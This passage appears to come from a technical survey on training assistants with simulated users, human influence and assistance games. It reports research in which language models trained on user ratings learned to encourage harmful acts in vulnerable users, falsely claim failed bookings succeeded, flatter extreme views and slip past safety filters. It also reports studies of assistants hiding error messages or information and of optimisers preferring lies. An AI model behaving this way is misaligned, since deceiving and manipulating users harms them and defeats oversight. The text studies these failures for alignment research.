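Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when recent commercial models played the user. With specially trained simulators, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 per cent with GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that earlier measurement, part of the gap may be due to the newer agent rather than the simulators.

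### How errors accumulate over a conversation

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to make the simulator realistic before training begins. Let δ_i be the simulator's error at turn i, which they define as the total difference between the probabilities that the simulator and a real user give to each possible response, averaged over real conversations with the assistant. If no reward is larger than R_max and the conversation has H turns, the assistant's total reward with real users differs from its total with the simulator by at most

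R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i,

where i runs from 0 to H − 1. The factor H − i appears because a wrong response can send the rest of the conversation in a different direction, so an early error affects more turns than a late one.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error is 0.1 at every turn, which means the simulator assigns 5 per cent of the probability to the wrong responses. The bound is 1.5 for a conversation of 5 turns and 21 for one of 20 turns. But no assistant can earn more than 20 in 20 turns, so the bound guarantees nothing for the longer conversation. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out.

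Wang and colleagues' method, Calibrated Interactive RL, fine-tunes the simulator on human conversations and freezes it before training the assistant. Uncalibrated simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the solution, and assistants learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues report that practising with a simulator worked better than training on recorded conversations, and that calibrating the simulator first improved the results further.

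However, the size of δ_i depends on the assistant, because the average is over that assistant's conversations. Calibration can make the error small for the assistants in the records, but training then produces a different assistant, for which the error may be larger.

Suppose an assistant can either write a draft immediately, which earns a reward of 0.6, or ask the user a question first. If she answers, the draft earns 1, and if she gives up, it earns nothing. The simulator always answers, while real users answer 40 per cent of the time. Before training, the assistant never asks, so it never encounters this error and δ is 0. During training it tries a few questions, earns 1 each time, and learns to always ask. The error on the user's reply is now 1.2, and the average reward with real users has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. Records of the original assistant's conversations could not have prevented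 this, because it asked no questions in them.

### The cost of freezing the simulator

A frozen simulator gives the assistant a single POMDP with fixed transition probabilities. Training is more stable than with a partner who is also learning, and developers can repeat an experiment exactly or compare two assistants under the same conditions. But the assistant cannot tell the simulator's errors from facts about users. In the example, the simulated users always answer questions, and a better learning algorithm would only find and exploit this sooner. Testing with other simulators would reveal the mistake only if some of them sometimes refused to answer. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest many simulators are too cooperative in similar ways.

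Suh and colleagues warn that even their fine-tuned simulator may behave unrealistically as training leads the assistant into conversations unlike any in the records. As one remedy, they propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later.

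They also suggest periodically updating the simulator with records of people using the improved assistant, as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked. In the example, the new records would show that most users don't answer, although this has the same limits as any retraining loop. Zhou and colleagues recommend a less demanding check: using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

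More realistic messages would not make these simulators policy-dependent. Suh and colleagues' simulator was fine-tuned on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, which reflect how people wrote to those models and what they had learned about the models' abilities. Someone who has worked for a month with an assistant that asks good questions might start with a much shorter request and let the assistant ask for the details. The simulator would still write its opening message as if for the old assistant. As in Overcooked, most human trials are too short to reveal this change.

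## Influence on the human: useful, harmful and unintended

When the human's responses are part of the transition probabilities, an AI can also earn reward by changing what she does. In the kitchen with two jobs, the AI collided with the switching cook to move her from onions to plates.

The calculation uses only the results of an action, so it treats informing the cook and manipulating her alike. Suppose the AI could try to move her to plates by telling her either truthfully that plates would earn more or falsely that the onions have gone off. If the truth persuades her 80 per cent of the time and the lie 95 per cent, the lie has the higher expected reward. In the equation for P(s′ | s, a_R), the two messages differ only in how likely they are to move her. An optimiser would choose the truth only if the model included some disadvantage of lying, such as the chance that she finds out and stops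 listening.

### Robots that expect people to make room

Influence is often useful, and a robot that ignores its own influence can get stuck. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe what they call the "freezing robot" problem in existing navigation programs. Once a crowd is complex enough, the program classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that the robot may instead make unnecessary manoeuvres.

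Suppose a robot rejects any path with more than a 5 per cent risk of collision and predicts a 1 per cent risk from each person near the path. It would go past five people, at a combined risk of about 4.9 per cent, but stop for ten, at about 9.6 per cent. If it expected nine out of ten people in its way to step aside, the predicted risk from each would fall to 0.1 per cent, and it could pass all ten at a combined risk of about 1 per cent.

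The programs that froze had assumed that pedestrians' movements do not depend on what the robot does. Trautman and Krause address this by having the robot anticipate that people will cooperate to avoid collisions. The pedestrians can still be part of the robot's environment.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, apply the same idea to a self-driving car that meets a human driver. The car chooses its controls u_R to maximise

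R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)),

where x is the current state of the road and u_H* is the driver's predicted response, the controls u_H that maximise her own reward R_H(x, u_R, u_H). Sadigh and colleagues estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning. Since the driver responds to the car's whole planned sequence of controls, this is a leader–follower problem, and *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of the work, describes it that way.

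A self-driving car that treats a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that predicts her response merges in front and relies on her to brake. In other situations, the predictive car blocked two lanes to make the driver move to a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. The user study suggested that the car could influence real drivers in the intended ways.

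The car and the driver have separate rewards, unlike the players in an assistance game. Backing up at an intersection helps the driver, but merging in front of her may benefit only the car, by getting it to its destination sooner. The plan also depends on the model of how she responds. Suppose merging gains 1 if she brakes and loses 1,000 if she does not. The car should then merge only if the probability that she brakes is above 99.9 per cent. Under a model in which she always makes the best response, that probability is 100 per cent. If one driver in 200 is looking at a phone and does not brake, merging loses about 4 on average.

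*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by letting the car test the driver first. The car keeps a belief about her driving style or attention level and earns extra reward for actions that reduce the entropy of that belief. For example, it might inch forward at an intersection to see whether she slows down. This worked significantly better than waiting for her ordinary driving to reveal the same information.

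People also adapt to a machine that steers them. In a study by Aronson and Short (2024), participants noticed when a robot's assistance changed and worked out new ways to control it. In another, members of the public managed to pick up a cup with a robot whose "assistance" directed them towards the wrong goals. A response model that fits people on their first encounter may therefore be wrong after several.

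### Training on approval

The driver's response changes how well the car does, but it does not determine how anyone scores the car. When a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the user's response is the reward, so the chatbot can get more reward by influencing the user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their ratings. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, then trained it to make its well-rated replies more likely and its badly rated ones less likely. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

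| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Claim success, question the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
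| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward it. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not require that particular cue.

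A small share of vulnerable users is enough because the model can give different people different replies. Suppose good advice earns an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, while encouragement earns 0.9 from vulnerable users and 0.1 from the others. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and the model had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would average 0.116, so the model would give good advice. If the model can tell the two groups apart, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average from 0.6 to 0.606. A smaller vulnerable group reduces this gain but never turns it into a loss.

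Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data had little effect on the harm, even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting, and in some settings the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had missed. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

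The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding the safety examples improved the scores even though the harmful behaviour remained. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

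The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in the advice setting were unrealistic. As with any simulator, some of the rewarded behaviour may reflect simulation errors. The results show that models can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, but not how many such users there are. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on feedback from real evaluators learned to mislead them.

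### What an assistance game changes

An assistance game seems to remove this incentive because its reward depends on θ rather than on anyone's rating. Suppose a flight booking has failed. If the assistant claims that it succeeded, the user approves 90 per cent of the time but ends up without a flight. If the assistant admits the failure, she approves 30 per cent of the time and books another flight, which is worth 1 to her. An assistant rewarded for her approval should lie, because it then expects 0.9 rather than 0.3. An assistant rewarded for what she wanted gets 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying.

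*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a piece of software that installs correctly half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. By default she sees no record of the installation, so she should not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant turns the record on, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which earns the pair 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas Lang and colleagues (2024) had earlier shown that training on human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

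This protection holds only if the user's θ stays fixed, the AI's prior over θ includes what she wants, and the human model correctly describes how her behaviour depends on θ.

The booking problem can return if the assistant's human model is wrong. A designer cannot write θ into a real assistant, so the assistant has to estimate it from evidence such as ratings. If its human model assumes that users approve only when they get what they wanted, it would treat approval after a false confirmation as evidence that users like that outcome. It would then maximise r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for the wrong θ and give the same false confirmation again. A better model would include the fact that the user cannot see whether the booking worked.

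The experiments in *AvE* show that an assistant with a wrong prior over a human's goals can stop her from reaching her goal. A simulated human in a small grid tries to reach a goal but is surrounded by four heavy blocks. An assistant can move the blocks and infers her goal from her movements. When it considered two possible goals and one was correct, she always reached it. When the correct goal was missing from its list, she succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, and when it considered every cell in the grid, in 50 per cent. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on top of her goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it never moved the block.

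### Preferences that the AI can change

Even a perfect prior and human model would not determine what the AI should do if θ changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover this case. In its dynamic-reward MDP, the transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next θ, so the AI's actions can change what the person wants.

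In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially does not want to see them and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at 100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 over three steps and 800 over ten, so it should convert him, even though the original Bob would never have agreed to this.

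A designer can add Bob's preferences to the state, like the switching cook's memory, and predict his behaviour correctly. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this does not settle which of Bob's preferences, as they change over time, should be used to judge the result. They compare eight possible answers and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
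| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores what the person wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can keep the person from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
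| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step at a time | Still allows some influence and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

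The initial-reward objective resembles an assistance game in which the AI learns θ once and then treats it as fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this objective can still give the AI a reason to change the person. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If the AI encourages him, he becomes one, dislikes it, and rates each further step at −10. An AI that maximises his original preferences would keep encouraging him.

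Shortening the AI's planning horizon is not a reliable solution either. Converting Bob brings a benefit only after three steps, so an AI that plans one or two steps ahead has no reason to do it. But a recommendation system that plans one step ahead would choose clickbait, which gets a click now and damages the user's trust later. A longer horizon would let the system account for that damage.

Under unambiguous desirability, the AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Of the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But the two versions of Bob disagree so strongly that only inaction qualifies. Better data would not remove this disagreement,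 because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows all the possible preferences and how they change.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

Emmons and colleagues keep θ fixed and find three reasons why an assistant with exactly the human's goals might still interfere with her observations. They define an action as interfering if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given her more information about the state.

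One reason an assistant may hide information from a human is that it knows something she does not. Suppose she has to choose among several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides an option, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole withholds no information from a human who knows it. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to hide individual items either, though real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

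The assistant may also interfere to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both lack a graphics processor. She cares a lot about having one and only a little about the brand of the main processor, but the assistant doesn't know this. If she picks her favourite, the assistant learns only which brand she prefers. If it makes one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor, it can learn the more important preference from her choice and use it when choosing for her later. She could instead use her choice as a code for that preference, and the assistant would not need to mislead her, but few people would do that. If she can tell the assistant what she wants, it has no reason to alter the display.

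The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can learn from a manual which setting is better and by how much, or from a summary only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average value of about 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, for an average value of about 3.93, so the assistant should show her the summary.

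The three cases mislead the human to different degrees. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes, so they avoid the word "deception". But a human who takes the altered display at face value will wrongly believe that there is a graphics processor.

They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products but cannot say anything. When the assistant knew none of the second numbers, hiding products only reduced the reward. The more second numbers it knew, the more it gained from hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which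 made the choice for her.

The set-up is simple enough to calculate the harm a wrong human model would cause. Suppose the assistant knows two of the second numbers. If it hides four products, the remaining one is worth about 1.21 on average. This helps someone who chooses at random, who would average 1.00 from the full list. But someone who reliably picks the highest number she can see would average 1.33 from the full list, so an assistant that wrongly modelled her as random would leave her worse off.

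### Rewarding the human's ability to act

An AI could instead help a person without estimating θ at all, by increasing her control over what happens next. *AvE* measures this control as empowerment:

ℰ(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

Here A is a sequence of T actions by the human, S_T is the final state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so four reachable states give 2 bits. The assistant receives an ordinary reward, such as one for avoiding collisions, plus a constant times the human's empowerment.

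In the grid with four blocks, an assistant with this reward cleared a way out, and the human reached her goal in all 100 trials. She needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred her goal from a correct list of two possible goals and 1.9 when it knew the goal. Empowerment avoided the failures caused by a wrong list, but it was slower when the list was short and correct.

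Computing empowerment takes too long for training with real people, so *AvE* (Du et al.) replaces it with the variance of the final states in simulated runs. In a video game where people land a spacecraft, the assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version that works in larger tasks. Its "effective empowerment" is

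ℰ(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ I(a_t^H; s⁺ | s_t) ],

where s⁺ is a state a random number of steps in the future. Instead of considering everything the human could do, this formula uses the policy she follows, so the AI can estimate it from observed behaviour. The method did better than earlier ones in more complicated versions of the grid and also worked in Overcooked.

The paper also proves that, if the AI plans far enough ahead, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward. The proof assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, that she and the AI can eventually reach every state, and that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states. The last assumption is especially strong, because people care about a few outcomes far more than most others. The average is over all those possible rewards, so the result does not guarantee that the AI helps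 any particular person.

In the kitchen with two jobs, the human's choice determines whether the team produces a dish, whichever job the AI does. Her empowerment over one round is therefore 1 bit whether the AI handles plates or onions, although the team can earn twice as much when it handles onions. Effective empowerment is also limited as a measure for the onion cook, because she always takes the same action. That action carries no information about the future, so the measure is zero whatever the AI does. An AI that could influence her might even raise the measure by making her less predictable, whether or not she benefited.

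### The formulation and the objective

The failed booking lets us separate the effect of the formulation from the effect of the objective. This table shows what the assistant should do under each combination of the two.

| | Reward is the user's approval | Reward is whether she gets a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Her policy is fixed | Lie (0.9 against 0.3) | Tell the truth (1 against 0) |
| Both policies are optimised | Either (both earn 1) | Tell the truth (1 against 0) |

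If both policies are optimised for approval, the user's best policy is to approve of everything, so the assistant has no reason to be honest or dishonest. Real users would not follow that policy, and the assistant could still lie to them. It would have a reason to tell the truth only if the reward changed. The manipulation that Williams and colleagues found therefore comes mainly from the objective. The problem of changing preferences also comes mainly from the objective, because a designer who models Bob as a second player still has to decide which of his preferences the game should reward.

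The single-agent formulation matters more in two of the cases that Emmons and colleagues describe. In one, the assistant alters the computer display because the designer has fixed a policy in which the human never uses her choices to communicate. In the other, it withholds the manual because the fixed policy includes mistakes. Neither would be necessary if the human played her part in the best pair of policies. But many people do choose naively and make mistakes, so assuming a perfect partner would not make the assistant's help suit them better. A designer who fixes the human's policy has to check that the human's supposed errors are real, because the assistant will use them to decide what she sees.
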